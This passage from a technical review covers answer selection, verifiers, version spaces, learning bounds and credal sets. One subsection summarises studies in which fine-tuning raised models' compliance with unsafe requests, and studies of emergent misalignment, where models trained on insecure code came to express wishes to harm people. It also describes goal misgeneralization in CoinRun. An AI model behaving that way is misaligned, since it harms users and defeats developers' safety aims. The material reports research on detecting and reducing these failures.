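This guarantee covers the returned output, but it needs an extra assumption. A more cautious threshold can only add answers to a list, so the list never loses an acceptable one. When the output is a single answer, a more cautious threshold replaces it with a later candidate, which may be worse. The proof therefore assumes that more caution does not lower quality on average. Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues expect this to hold if, for example, the candidates come from progressively stronger models, but they acknowledge that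 it is harder to verify than the corresponding condition for lists. For repeated draws from one model, it depends on whether answers with higher confidence scores are better, which a good selector also requires.

### How much selection loses

On a benchmark with known answers, researchers can measure both coverage and the accuracy of the returned answer. They usually report coverage as pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ attempts is correct.

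Sunkaraneni, Beneventano and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models*, tested selection among generated patches on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software issues from real projects. A patch is correct if it passes tests hidden from the system. GPT-5.4 nano, a small OpenAI model, attempted each task eight times independently. A selector then chose among the eight patches in two stages. First, a language model judged each patch separately several times and dropped those that never got a favourable verdict. Then GPT-5.4 nano compared the remaining patches in pairs, and the patch with the most wins became the answer. A patch won a pair only if it won in both orders of presentation, to remove any bias towards the patch shown first.

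A single attempt solved 67.0% of the tasks. The eight attempts included a correct patch for 79.0% of the tasks, and the selector returned a correct patch for 76.4%. Of the 118 tasks for which the selector did not return a correct patch, 105 had no correct patch among the attempts, and 13 had one that the selector did not choose.

Selection accuracy was therefore 97%, but even a poor selector does well on easy tasks, where most of the eight patches are correct. On average, 68.4% of the patches in the pool were correct (the 67.0% comes from a separate run), so choosing at random would have given a selection accuracy of 87%.

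The loss was much larger in a study of geometry. Yue and Qu (2026), in *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry*, used 441 problems, including 406 that an existing solver had failed to solve. A fine-tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, read a formal description of each problem rewritten in ordinary language, then wrote 16 derivations, each ending in a number. A second fine-tuned copy, the verifier, was trained on 31,701 labelled derivations to estimate the probability that each final number was correct. The selector grouped attempts with the same number, added up weights based on the verifier's estimates, and returned the number with the highest total. Yue and Qu compared selectors on the same set of attempts, so any differences between them came from selection alone.

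The 16 attempts included the correct number for 68.93% of the problems, but the selector returned it for only 37.99%. A plain majority vote returned it for 33.56%. Doubling the attempts from 8 to 16 raised the share of problems with a correct attempt by 8.6 percentage points, but the share for which the selector returned the correct number rose by only 0.1 points. Among problems with a correct attempt, the selector's success rate fell from 63% to 55%.

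The table compares these results with others from Sunkaraneni and colleagues. The last column shows the selection accuracy of a random pick from the same attempts.

| Task and number of attempts | Average attempt | Coverage | Returned accuracy | Selection accuracy | Random pick |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software issues, GPT-5.4 nano, 8 | 68.4% | 79.0% | 76.4% | 97% | 87% |
| Software issues, Gemma-4-31B, 8 | 56.0% | 74.8% | 61.0% | 82% | 75% |
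| Competition mathematics, Qwen2.5-3B, 8 | 48.8% | 75.0% | 71.2% | 95% | 65% |
| Formal proofs, Goedel-Prover-V2-8B, 5 | 19.5% | 32.3% | 25.0% | 77% | 60% |
| Geometry, Qwen2.5-7B (Yue and Qu), 16 | 24.2% | 68.9% | 38.0% | 55% | 35% |

The two rows on software issues have similar coverage, but the selector lost 2.6 points on one and 13.8 on the other. The Gemma selector's use of only pairwise comparisons explains little of the difference, since GPT-5.4 nano reached 75.7% with comparisons alone. Returning the shortest patch would have worked slightly better for Gemma, at 62.8%, but it solved only 29.4% of the tasks with patches from another model.

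In the proof experiment, the selector had no access to a proof checker, and its gain over a single attempt could be due to chance (p = 0.064). With a checker, the system could test all five proofs and return a valid one if any existed, so returned accuracy would equal coverage.

Coverage also depends on what counts as acceptable. The geometry study counted an attempt as correct if its final number was right, whatever the reasoning. Yue and Qu took 195 problems that the attempts covered and chose one derivation with the right number for each. They used GPT-5.4 to judge whether the given facts supported each derivation, without indicating whether the number was right. It rated 12 of the 195 derivations as sound, and human reviewers agreed with all 20 of the verdicts they checked. Other attempts at the same problems may have been sound, and about 12% of the rejections concerned details of the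 figure that the text did not settle. Still, the attempts probably contain a valid derivation for far fewer than 68.93% of problems.

### A vote settles on the commonest answer

The simplest selector returns the most frequent answer. Bay and Yearick (2026) prove in *When More Sampling Hurts* that, as the number of attempts grows, this vote settles on the model's most probable answer, because each answer's share of the votes approaches the model's probability of giving it (the law of large numbers). The vote's accuracy on a problem therefore approaches 100% if the most probable answer is correct and zero if it is wrong. Even when it is wrong, coverage approaches 100%, provided the model has some chance of giving the correct answer.

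Suppose a model gives the correct answer 30% of the time and one particular wrong answer 40% of the time, with the rest scattered over many others. Ten attempts include the correct answer with probability 97%. But if a vote selects the most common answer, it returns the correct one only about 11% of the time with 100 attempts, and almost never with 1,000.

As the number of attempts per problem grows, the vote's accuracy across a benchmark approaches the share of problems on which the model's most common answer is correct. Bay and Yearick measured this limit using 256 attempts by Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small and now old model, at each of 500 mathematics problems. Coverage reached 88%, but the vote's accuracy levelled off at 45% after about 64 attempts.

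Voting was still much better than a single attempt, which was right about 27% of the time. The correct answer made up more than half of the attempts on only 20% of the problems. On many others it was still the most common answer, because the wrong answers differed from each other. Voting works badly when a model keeps making the same mistake.

The geometry study shows how this limits the value of extra attempts. The weighted vote returned the correct number 76% of the time when it appeared in three or more of the 16 attempts, 14% when it appeared in two, and 4.9% when it appeared in one. Picking an attempt at random would do better in the last case, at 6.25%. Returning the attempt with the highest verifier score did better than the vote on problems with one correct attempt (15%) but worse on those with three or more (68%).

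Extra attempts raise coverage by adding a correct answer to a pool that had none. At first the pool usually contains only one correct answer, and a vote rarely picks an answer that appears once. This helps explain why coverage could rise by 8.6 points in the geometry study while the accuracy of the returned answers hardly moved.

### A verifier lets wrong answers through

A verifier checks each answer separately, so it can in principle recognise a correct answer that appears only once. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, derives an exact formula for a system that returns a random candidate from those the verifier accepts. Let $p$ be the probability that a candidate is correct, $\tau$ the probability that the verifier accepts a correct candidate, and $f$ the probability that it accepts a wrong one. If the candidates for a given problem are independent, $N$ of them give a success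 rate of

$$S_N = \frac{\tau p}{s}\,\big(1-(1-s)^N\big), \qquad s = \tau p + f(1-p).$$

The fraction $\tau p/s$ is the share of accepted candidates that are correct. The expression in brackets is the probability that the verifier accepts at least one candidate. Drawing more candidates raises this probability towards 1 but does not change the fraction, so the success rate cannot exceed $\tau p/s$.

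Suppose 10% of candidates are correct, and the verifier accepts 90% of correct candidates and 10% of wrong ones. In 20 attempts, it accepts an average of 1.8 correct candidates and 1.8 wrong ones. Coverage, the chance that at least one candidate is correct, is 88%, but the success rate, the chance that the returned answer is correct, is 49%. More attempts add wrong acceptances as fast as correct ones on average, so the success rate never exceeds 50%.

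The ceiling is lower on harder problems. If only 1% of candidates are correct, the same verifier accepts 11 wrong candidates for every correct one, so the ceiling is about 8%, even though 500 attempts would still give 99% coverage. Repeated sampling adds most coverage on problems like this, where the model is rarely right and an accepted answer is least trustworthy.

A system can instead return the candidate with the highest verifier score. As the pool of candidates grows, the system's success rate approaches the share of correct answers among candidates with the very highest scores, which may be higher or lower than the share among all accepted candidates. If some wrong answers get the top scores, a larger pool is more likely to contain one of them, and the success rate can fall. The constrained optimiser in the first section failed in a similar way when it selected a point from the small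 infeasible corner of a mostly feasible set.

Tests that run the code can be good verifiers. *Fewer Bits, More Tries* (Galanti, Susskind and Malach, 2026) compared eight attempts by a 7-billion-parameter Qwen coding model with one attempt by its 32-billion-parameter relative. When the benchmarks' own tests were used to select a program, the smaller model essentially matched the larger one on one benchmark and beat it on three. Selection was less reliable when the model had to write its own tests. On BigCodeBench, the main limit was that these tests often failed to tell correct programs from wrong ones. LiveCodeBench had the additional problem that even a large set of attempts often contained no correct program.

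A verifier's error rate on one model may not apply to the next. Iyengar compared 17 older models on a set of short programming tasks, using a basic test suite as the verifier and a more thorough one to decide which programs were correct. The basic tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs by Vicuna-7B, the lowest rate, and 31% of those by GPT-4o, the highest. The more accurate a model was, the more often its wrong programs passed. A team that upgrades its generator therefore needs to measure the verifier's errors again.

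Asking several verifiers helps only if they make different mistakes. Iyengar used published verdicts from eight language-model judges on answers to 500 mathematics problems. A third of the 11,015 wrong answers were accepted by at least six judges. Using the majority verdict from nine calls to randomly chosen judges, instead of one call, raised the acceptance rate from 93.1% to 95.5% for correct answers, but also from 50.7% to 53.4% for wrong ones. The success rate changed by between −0.3 and +0.1 percentage points. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, nine calls reduced wrong acceptances by a quarter and raised the success rate by up to 4.8 points.

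### Coverage carries no information about which answer is good

Better selectors can reduce these losses, but Sunkaraneni and colleagues prove that coverage alone cannot give a selector the information it needs. In their construction, one of $M$ possible actions is bad. The model proposes each action with equal probability, whichever one is bad, so a proposal is good with probability $1-1/M$ and good proposals are common.

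Now take any two actions, $i$ and $j$, and a comparator that has no information about which action is bad. To be useful, the comparator must prefer $j$ more than half the time when $i$ is bad, and $i$ more than half the time when $j$ is bad. But the proposals have the same distribution in both cases, so the comparator must behave the same way in both, and it cannot prefer each action to the other more than half the time. Drawing more proposals does not change this.

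A random pick does well in this example because nearly every action is good. Suppose instead that only one of 100 actions is good, and the model again proposes each with equal probability. Five hundred proposals include the good action with probability 99.3%, but a deployed system that selects among them with no other information returns it only 1% of the time, averaged over the 100 possibilities for which action is good. The text and frequency of real answers often give some clue to their quality, but coverage does not show how strong that clue is.

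Sunkaraneni and colleagues also prove a positive result: a weak clue can be enough. Suppose that, for every pair of a good and a bad candidate, the comparator prefers the good one with probability at least $\tfrac12+\sigma$. Compare each pair $r$ times, where $r$ is odd, and let the majority decide. If the votes are independent, the wrong candidate wins a given pair with probability at most $e^{-2r\sigma^2}$. Among $k$ candidates there are fewer than $k^2$ such pairs, so every good candidate beats every bad one except with probability at most

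$$k^2 e^{-2r\sigma^2}.$$

When this happens, a good candidate wins the tournament. If there are $U$ bad candidates, each good one has at least $U$ wins, and each bad one has at most $U-1$, because it can beat only other bad ones.

With eight candidates and a comparator that is right 60% of the time on every pair, 359 votes per pair bring the bound below 5%. If the comparator is right 70% of the time, 91 votes are enough. Halving the comparator's advantage over chance, from 20 percentage points to 10, therefore roughly quadruples the votes needed. Both vote counts are higher than necessary, because the bound counts more pairs than there can be.

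Requiring the comparator to beat chance on every pair is demanding. Suppose it is right 90% of the time on three fifths of the pairs and 15% of the time on the rest, for an average accuracy of 60%. After many votes it is right every time on the first group and wrong every time on the second, so the average is still 60%. Even if the votes on a given pair are independent, repetition makes an error certain wherever the comparator is usually wrong. The wrong mathematics answers that six or more judges accepted are mistakes of this kind. In the software experiment, 75.5% of the tasks were solved with one vote per pair and 76.2% with three, and further judging added little.

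New information can help a comparator even when repetition does not. Sunkaraneni and colleagues took eight patches per task from another model, Qwen3.6-27B, and changed only the information given to the comparator. Adding the project's code raised the comparator's average advantage over chance from 4 to 9 percentage points, and returned accuracy from 67.0% to 69.6%. The patches were the same in both cases, so coverage stayed at 79.2%.

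## Version spaces, and the hypothesis that training returns

The selectors in the last section chose among finished answers to one question. Training selects a function that will answer every question, and many functions usually fit the same data. Mitchell (1977), in *Version Spaces*, described a way to keep track of all of them. His method starts with every rule a program can express and discards each one that conflicts with an observation. The remaining rules form the version space. Mitchell discussed the method in the context of Meta-DENDRAL, a program that learned rules about chemical spectroscopy.

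### From 973 hypotheses to six

Let $H$ be the hypothesis class, meaning all the functions the learner can return, and let $c$ be the true function. The version space for training data $D$ is

$$VS_{H,D} = \{h \in H :\ h(x) = c(x) \text{ for every example } (x, c(x)) \text{ in } D\}.$$

*Concept Learning and the General-to-Specific Ordering*, a chapter of Mitchell's 1997 textbook, works through a small case in which a learner predicts on which days a man called Aldo enjoys his favourite water sport. Six attributes describe a day. The sky has three possible values and the other five have two each, which makes 96 kinds of day. A hypothesis is a list of required conditions, such as "sunny, with a strong wind". There are 973 different hypotheses, including one that rejects every day.

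| Day observed | Did Aldo enjoy it? | Hypotheses left |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | | 973 |
| Sunny, warm, normal humidity, strong wind, warm water, steady forecast | Yes | 64 |
| The same, but with high humidity | Yes | 32 |
| Rainy, cold, high humidity, strong wind, warm water, changing forecast | No | 28 |
| Sunny, warm, high humidity, strong wind, cool water, changing forecast | Yes | 6 |

After the first day, a surviving hypothesis must either require that day's value or ignore the attribute, for each of the six attributes, which leaves $2^6 = 64$ hypotheses. The second day rules out any condition on humidity. The third day, which was cold and rainy, removes the four hypotheses that would have accepted it. The fourth rules out conditions on the water and the forecast.

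The six surviving hypotheses require sun alone, warm air alone, sun and warm air, sun and strong wind, warm air and strong wind, or all three conditions. They give the same answer on only 40 of the 96 kinds of day. The hypothesis "warm air" accepts 48 kinds of day and the one requiring all three conditions accepts eight, so which days are accepted depends heavily on the hypothesis the learner returns.

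FIND-S, one of the chapter's selection rules, returns the hypothesis with the most conditions. Using it amounts to assuming that Aldo dislikes a day unless the data imply that he likes it. According to the chapter, it is unclear whether this is better than choosing the hypothesis with the fewest conditions. More data would settle which hypothesis to choose, and a well-chosen example helps most. Three of the six hypotheses in the version space accept a sunny, warm day with a light wind, so observing Aldo on such a day would halve the version space whether he liked it or not.

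### When the truth is outside the class

If $H$ contains the true function (the realizability assumption) and the labels are correct, no example can eliminate that function. This guarantees its existence in the version space.

Suppose Aldo enjoys sunny or cloudy days and dislikes rainy ones. No list of required conditions can express "sunny or cloudy". If the training data contains one sunny day and one cloudy day, both enjoyable and otherwise identical, every surviving hypothesis must place no condition on the sky. All 32 survivors therefore wrongly classify an otherwise identical rainy day as enjoyable. If that rainy day is later added with its correct label, the version space becomes empty, which at least reveals the problem. Until then, the hypotheses fit the data and agree about the rainy day. A single wrong label can cause a similar failure, because it eliminates the true function.

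The learner could avoid the problem by admitting every possible function. There are $2^{96}$ ways to label the 96 kinds of day, and one of them must be right. But for any kind of day the learner has not seen, exactly half the surviving functions output yes and half output no. The existence guarantee is then certain to hold but doesn't help the learner classify a new kind of day, just like the certified set in the first section that contained every model.

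### A bound on every consistent hypothesis

For a restricted class, enough random examples give a much stronger result. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David (2014), in *Understanding Machine Learning*, derive it for a finite class as follows:

1. Call a hypothesis bad if it is wrong with probability above $\varepsilon$ on a random input from the training distribution.
2. A bad hypothesis is right on one random example with probability at most $1-\varepsilon$. It is right on $m$ independent examples with probability at most $(1-\varepsilon)^m$, which is at most $e^{-\varepsilon m}$.
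3. There are at most $|H|$ bad hypotheses, so the probability that any of them fits all the examples is at most $|H|e^{-\varepsilon m}$.
4. This probability is at most $\delta$ if

$$m \;\ge\; \frac{\ln|H| + \ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon}.$$

For a class of $2^{20}$ hypotheses, about a million, with $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the numerator is 13.86 + 3.00, so 1,686 examples are enough. With probability at least 95%, every hypothesis that fits them all has an error of at most 1%. Doubling the size of the class adds only 69 examples. For Aldo's 973 hypotheses and a 10% error, the bound requires 99 examples, so it guarantees nothing after four.

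This guarantee is universal, so if a model is acceptable when its error is at most $\varepsilon$, every member of the version space is acceptable and any rule for selecting from it will return an acceptable model. Haussler (1986), in *Quantifying the inductive bias in concept learning*, likewise argues that anyone who finds a rule from a class of simple rules that fits a large enough sample can trust it, "no matter what our method is".

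The four steps never use realizability. It ensures that at least one hypothesis fits the examples, so that the version space has a member to return. The guarantee that every member is acceptable comes from the number of examples.

The bound is hard to meet in practice because real classes are large. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David mention the class of all predictors that a programmer could write in at most $10^9$ bits of C++. This class is finite, but at the same $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ the bound requires about 69 billion examples. Other bounds replace the size of the class with its Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. The class of intervals on a line is infinite but has dimension 2, because any interval that contains the outer two of three points also contains the middle one.

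When there are too few examples to guarantee that every hypothesis fitting them is accurate, the choice among those hypotheses can matter even on the training distribution. *Multiclass Learnability and the ERM principle* (Daniely, Sabato and colleagues, 2013) gives an extreme case, which can be illustrated with a population of a million people. Each hypothesis picks out a group, labels every member with a name that identifies the group, and labels everyone else "none". The true hypothesis is the one whose group is empty, so every example is labelled "none".

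One learner returns the empty group unless an example identifies a different group, and a second returns the group of everyone it has not seen. Both fit the data perfectly. After 300 random examples, the first learner has an error of at most 1% with probability at least 95%, whichever group is the true one. When the true group is empty, the second learner is wrong about at least 999,700 of the million people. If the population is infinite, no sample size guarantees that the second learner does well.

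This gap arises only when the number of possible labels is very large. Daniely and colleagues note that for yes-or-no labels, all learners that minimise training error need about the same amount of data in the worst case, up to a factor of $\ln(1/\varepsilon)$.

### Near-optimal models

Most real data are noisy, and often no model in the class is perfect. The natural replacement for the version space is the set of models whose error is close to the lowest achievable. Statisticians call this a Rashomon set, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. *Model Class Selection* (Cecil and Mentch, 2025) traces the "Rashomon effect" to a 2001 paper by Breiman and describes how researchers with different datasets can end up with entirely different models that perform about equally well.

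Dey and Williams (2023), in *Valid Inference for Machine Learning Model Parameters*, use this idea to build a set with a guarantee. The set contains all model parameters $\theta$ whose average loss on the training sample is within $\varepsilon$ of the lowest. A model's true risk is its expected loss on new data from the training distribution, and $\theta_0$ denotes the parameters that minimize it. The set contains $\theta_0$ with probability at least $1-\alpha$ if the sample is large enough that, with at least that probability, training loss and true risk differ by at most $\varepsilon/2$ for all models at once.

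The proof is short. Let $\hat\theta$ have the lowest training loss. When the differences are that small,

$$\hat R(\theta_0) \le R(\theta_0) + \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2} \le R(\hat\theta) + \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2} \le \hat R(\hat\theta) + \varepsilon,$$

so $\theta_0$ is in the set. The same condition limits how bad the other members can be. Any member's true risk is at most $\varepsilon/2$ above its training loss, which is at most $\varepsilon$ above the lowest, which is at most $\varepsilon/2$ above $R(\theta_0)$. Every member is therefore within $2\varepsilon$ of the best.

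If the best classifier in the class has a 10% error and $\varepsilon$ is 0.02, no member of the version space has an error above 14%. For a class of $2^{20}$ classifiers, Hoeffding's inequality gives a required sample of about 88,000 examples for 95% confidence, which is 50 times as many as in the perfect case above, for a weaker result. Whether a 14% error is acceptable depends on the application, and being close to the best in the class doesn't help if the whole class is poor.

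Models with similar error rates can also differ more in their behaviour when those rates are high. Two yes-or-no classifiers with 1% error can disagree on at most 2% of inputs, while two with 10% error can disagree on up to 20%.

Cecil and Mentch test whole classes of models, such as linear models and neural networks, rather than single models. With probability at least $1-\alpha$, their confidence set keeps any class that contains a best-performing model. This holds in large samples or, for some versions of the method, in samples of any size. The guarantee is only that such a class exists in the set and such a model exists in that class. A class with no best-performing model may stay in the set because there are too few data to reject it, and a class that does contain one also contains many bad models.

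### Inputs that were rare in training

The bounds in this section all measure error on the training distribution. Suppose a region of the input space contains 1% of training cases and 50% of deployment cases. A hypothesis that is wrong everywhere in that region and right everywhere else has an error of 1% on the training distribution and 50% in deployment. The guarantee for $\varepsilon = 0.01$ does not exclude this hypothesis, because its error on the training distribution does not exceed 0.01.

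A hypothesis this bad would probably not fit all 1,686 examples, because about 17 of them should come from the region. A hypothesis that is wrong on only part of the region is more likely to fit them. Suppose all but one of the $2^{20}$ hypotheses are right outside the region and wrong on half of it. Each has about a 1 in 4,700 chance of fitting every example, so on average about 220 of them do. Each one that fits has an error of 0.5% on the training distribution and is wrong on a quarter of deployment cases.

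More data can fix this if one knows how much the two distributions differ. If no kind of input is more than 50 times as common in deployment as in training, the deployment error is at most 50 times the training-distribution error. To bring the deployment error down to 1%, one would set $\varepsilon$ to 0.0002 and collect about 84,000 examples. If the region never occurs in training, no number of examples is enough.

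In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game, with the coin always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin elsewhere, the agent often ignored it and ran to the end. Getting the coin and running to the right had earned the same reward in every training level, so the reward could not distinguish between the two goals.

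### What picks the member

Version-space theory often leaves open which consistent hypothesis to choose. In practice, training returns one, and which one depends on the optimiser, the starting weights, the order of the data and when training stops.

The starting weights can determine which perfectly fitting model training returns. For example, a model might predict the temperature as $w_1$ times one thermometer's reading plus $w_2$ times another's, where both readings were always correct in the training data. Any weights that add up to 1 fit that data perfectly. Gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the weights in the direction that reduces the error fastest, changes both by the same amount here, so their difference never changes. If both weights start at 0, training ends at 0.5 and 0.5. If they start at 1 and −1, it ends at 1.5 and −0.5.

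The two models make identical predictions as long as both thermometers work. If the second thermometer fails and reads 0 when the true temperature is 20 degrees, the first model predicts 10 degrees and the second predicts 30. The weights 1 and 0, which fit the training data equally well, would have given the right answer, but nothing in either training run favored them.

In this example, the order of the data does not affect the end point, and stopping early only leaves the fit incomplete. A neural network has many separate solutions, and different data orders can lead to different ones.

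In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many different models that do equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. In one experiment, they trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, an image classifier, on the ImageNet photographs, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the data. Across the 50 networks, accuracy had a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points on ordinary test photographs and about 2.4 points on pixelated ones. Some networks were therefore clearly better than others at classifying pixelated photographs, although their accuracy on ordinary ones was nearly the same.

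### Seeds and safety in language models

Two later studies looked for the same kind of variation in the safety of language models. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, fine-tuned two small open models, Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B, on two sets of ordinary questions and answers, each with 14,624 examples and safety-related questions left out. They fine-tuned each model on each set five times, using different seeds, and gave every fine-tuned model 440 unsafe requests from the SORRY-Bench benchmark. A model's harmfulness score is the share of these requests it fulfilled, as judged by another language model.

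In the most extreme case, Llama-3.2-1B scored 0.73 with one seed and 0.82 with another after four passes through the same data, a gap of about 40 of the 440 requests. When a model always gives its most probable answer, any variation between runs comes from training. But the seed may not explain the whole gap here, because Fraser and colleagues also tested the models with some randomness in their answers, and they present these two scores as an example of both effects combined. If every answer were an independent draw, this randomness alone would typically spread five scores near 0.78 over four or five percentage points.

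Fine-tuning raised the harmfulness score substantially for every pairing of model and dataset. The score also depended on the training data, and stayed much lower when Fraser and colleagues trained the Llama model on its own answers to the same questions.

*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) tested a more dramatic failure, known as emergent misalignment. Earlier work had found that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, could express a wish to harm people after fine-tuning on insecure code, even in conversations unrelated to code. Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment on 12 open models, with two seeds each. They fine-tuned one copy of each model on 5,400 examples of insecure code and another on secure code, then had each copy complete 240 neutral sentences three times. A language model scored the completions for alignment from 0 to 10. They counted a model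 as misaligned if the insecure copy scored significantly worse than the secure one.

Two of the 12 models were misaligned on both seeds, three on only one, and seven on neither. The table shows how many points lower the insecure copy scored.

| Model | First seed | Second seed |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 3.06 | 4.42 |
| Qwen3-235B | 1.02 | 1.21 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.99 (not significant) | 2.06 |
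| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 1.34 (not significant) | 2.29 |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 0.34 (not significant) | 1.00 |

The seeds affected the scores less than the count of three inconsistent models suggests. In all three, the insecure copy scored lower on the first seed too, though not by a statistically significant amount. Still, a team that tested only one run of Llama-3.1-70B could have concluded that the training data were harmless, when the other seed would have shown a gap twice as large.

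Neither comparison across seeds shows that the models fit their training data equally well. Even with identical settings, one run may have learned its data more thoroughly than another, so the differences in safety could partly reflect differences in fit. D'Amour and colleagues, by contrast, compared networks with nearly equal accuracy on held-out photographs.

Schreiber and Goldstein measured skill at the training task, writing insecure code, at several points in each run. In one DeepSeek-V3.1 run, the model at step 8 had 93% of the skill it would eventually acquire and showed no significant misalignment. By the end of the run, after about 40 steps, it had become the model with the 3.06-point gap. Most of the difference in alignment therefore arose while task skill changed little, and the stopping time determined which model a developer would get.

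### When the preferences of training help

These results show that training can return a bad member of the set, but not that it usually does. There is good evidence that the way training selects a member often helps. ResNet-50 has about 25 million parameters, and ImageNet has about 1.3 million training photographs, far too few for the finite-class bound to give a useful guarantee. Yet the 50 networks that D'Amour and colleagues trained correctly classified about 76% of unseen photographs into a thousand categories. A function chosen at random from all those that fit the training photographs would do no better than guessing on new ones.

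Haussler shows that a learner that returns the shortest rule consistent with its data needs far fewer examples when the true rule is short. With 1,000 yes-or-no attributes, there are about $3^{1000}$ lists of required conditions, and the finite-class bound for 1% error at 95% confidence is about 110,000 examples. Only 1.3 billion of those lists have three conditions or fewer. If the true list is one of them, the bound falls to about 2,400 examples for a learner that always returns a shortest consistent list. Finding the shortest list is computationally intractable in general, but Haussler gives a fast method that comes close.

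A preference for short rules helps only if the right rule is short and no wrong rule that fits the training data is as short. In CoinRun, "run to the right" is at least as simple as "get the coin", so the preference gives no protection.

A large set of near-optimal models also gives developers a choice. If hundreds of models are about equally accurate, one of them may also be simpler, fairer or safer, and developers can switch to it while losing little accuracy. Cecil and Mentch cite several studies in which simple, interpretable models performed as well as complex ones on real problems.

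Early stopping is a choice of this kind. In each of the seven runs with emergent misalignment, Schreiber and Goldstein looked for the last saved model that was not significantly worse than its secure counterpart. On average, those models had acquired 93% of the task skill. They could not save intermediate models for GPT-4o, but training it with 3% of the usual learning rate removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the task performance.

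To choose this way, a developer has to measure misalignment separately, because it does not show up in the training loss, and then test the chosen model. The right stopping point also varied with the seed. In one run, Qwen3-235B was still safe at step 24, when it had learned 97% of the skill. In the other, the last safe model came at step 12, when it had learned only 75%, so the first run's stopping point would have been too late.

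## Credal sets, and the single distribution taken from them

A version space drops a hypothesis as soon as one example contradicts it, but this does not work for a hypothesis about chances. If a model puts a patient's chance of harm from a treatment at 10%, neither harm nor its absence contradicts the model. Evidence only makes some probability distributions more plausible than others, and several may stay plausible. Levi, in *On Indeterminate Probabilities* (1978), argued that a rational person in this position may hold a set of distributions. Walley developed the mathematics of such sets in *Statistical Reasoning with Imprecise Probabilities* (1991).

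Such a set is a credal set. González-García, Chau and colleagues (2026), in *Quantification of Credal Uncertainty*, use the standard definition, a closed and convex set of probability distributions. "Closed" means that the set includes its boundary. "Convex" means that if two distributions are in the set, so is every weighted average of them. For a credal set $Q$ and an event $A$, the lower and upper probabilities are

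$$\underline{p}(A) = \inf_{p \in Q} p(A), \qquad \overline{p}(A) = \sup_{p \in Q} p(A).$$

Walley interprets lower and upper probabilities as betting prices. Suppose harm has a lower probability of 0.01 and an upper probability of 0.30. Someone with these probabilities would pay up to 0.01 for a ticket worth 1 if harm occurs, sell one for 0.30 or more, and not trade at prices in between.

With two outcomes, the lower and upper probabilities of harm determine the credal set. With three or more outcomes, different credal sets can have the same lower and upper probabilities, as González-García and colleagues point out.

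### Building a set from relative likelihood

Löhr, Hofman and colleagues (2025), in *Credal Prediction based on Relative Likelihood*, build a credal set from training data as follows:

1. Find the model $\hat h$ with the highest likelihood $L$, which is the probability a model assigns to the outcomes in the data.
2. Compute every other model's relative likelihood, $\gamma(h) = L(h)/L(\hat h)$.
3. Choose a threshold $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, and keep every model with $\gamma(h) \ge \alpha$.
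4. For a new input, record the lowest and highest probability that the remaining models give to each outcome. The credal set contains every distribution within these limits.

Suppose 11 similar patients were treated and one was harmed. A model here is a single number $p$, the chance of harm, with likelihood $p(1-p)^{10}$. The best-fitting value is 1/11, or about 0.09. A chance of 0.25 makes the data 40% as probable as the best-fitting value does, so its relative likelihood is 0.40. With $\alpha = 0.25$, the set runs from about 0.01 to 0.30.

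Nobody can search through every neural network in this way, so Löhr and colleagues train 20. Ordinary training would produce networks that all cluster near the best fit, so the researchers stop training each one early, at a different target between $\alpha$ and 1. They also initialize the networks so that different ones assign nearly all probability to different labels.

In *Efficient Credal Prediction through Decalibration*, Hofman, Löhr and colleagues (2026) need only one trained network. For each label, they add a constant to the network's score and find how far they can raise or lower that constant before the relative likelihood falls below $\alpha$. This takes much less computation and works on large models that outsiders cannot retrain. But the same constant applies to every input, so the search cannot find a model that differs from the original only on a few unusual inputs.

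Unusual cases are the focus of Löhr, Hofman and colleagues (2026), in *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making*. They weight each training case by its similarity to the new input $x$. The weights add up to the evidence $e(x)$, and the weighted frequencies of the labels give an estimate $\hat p$. The method keeps every distribution $p$ with

$$\mathrm{KL}(\hat p \,\|\, p) \;\le\; \frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{e(x)},$$

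where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. For 11 equally similar patients, this gives the same interval as before. With 1,100 patients, 100 of whom suffered harm, the interval shrinks to between 0.077 and 0.106. An input unlike the training data has little evidence nearby, so its set is wide. In a test on images of blood cells, these sets grew substantially as corruption of the images reduced accuracy, while sets from other methods hardly grew.

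### Which sets have a coverage guarantee

In simple problems, likelihood sets have a guarantee about how often they contain the true model. Wilks's 1938 theorem gives the approximate distribution of the true model's relative likelihood in large samples. With one unknown number, a relative likelihood threshold of 0.25 gives about 90% coverage. For 11 patients and a true chance of harm of 0.25, the exact coverage is 92%.

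However, the threshold is not a coverage level. With ten unknown numbers, a threshold of 0.25 keeps the true model only about 1% of the time. The resulting range for any one of the ten numbers still contains the true value about 90% of the time, because a model can be right about one number and wrong about the others.

Wilks's theorem also requires the class to contain the true model and the data to be plentiful relative to the number of parameters. Large neural networks rarely meet these conditions. In addition, 20 networks are only a small sample of those above the threshold. Löhr and colleagues (2026) leave open whether their sets allow guarantees like those of conformal prediction. Researchers also build credal sets from ordinary ensembles, from networks trained to output intervals, and from Bayesian networks with several different priors. None of these constructions has a general coverage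 guarantee.

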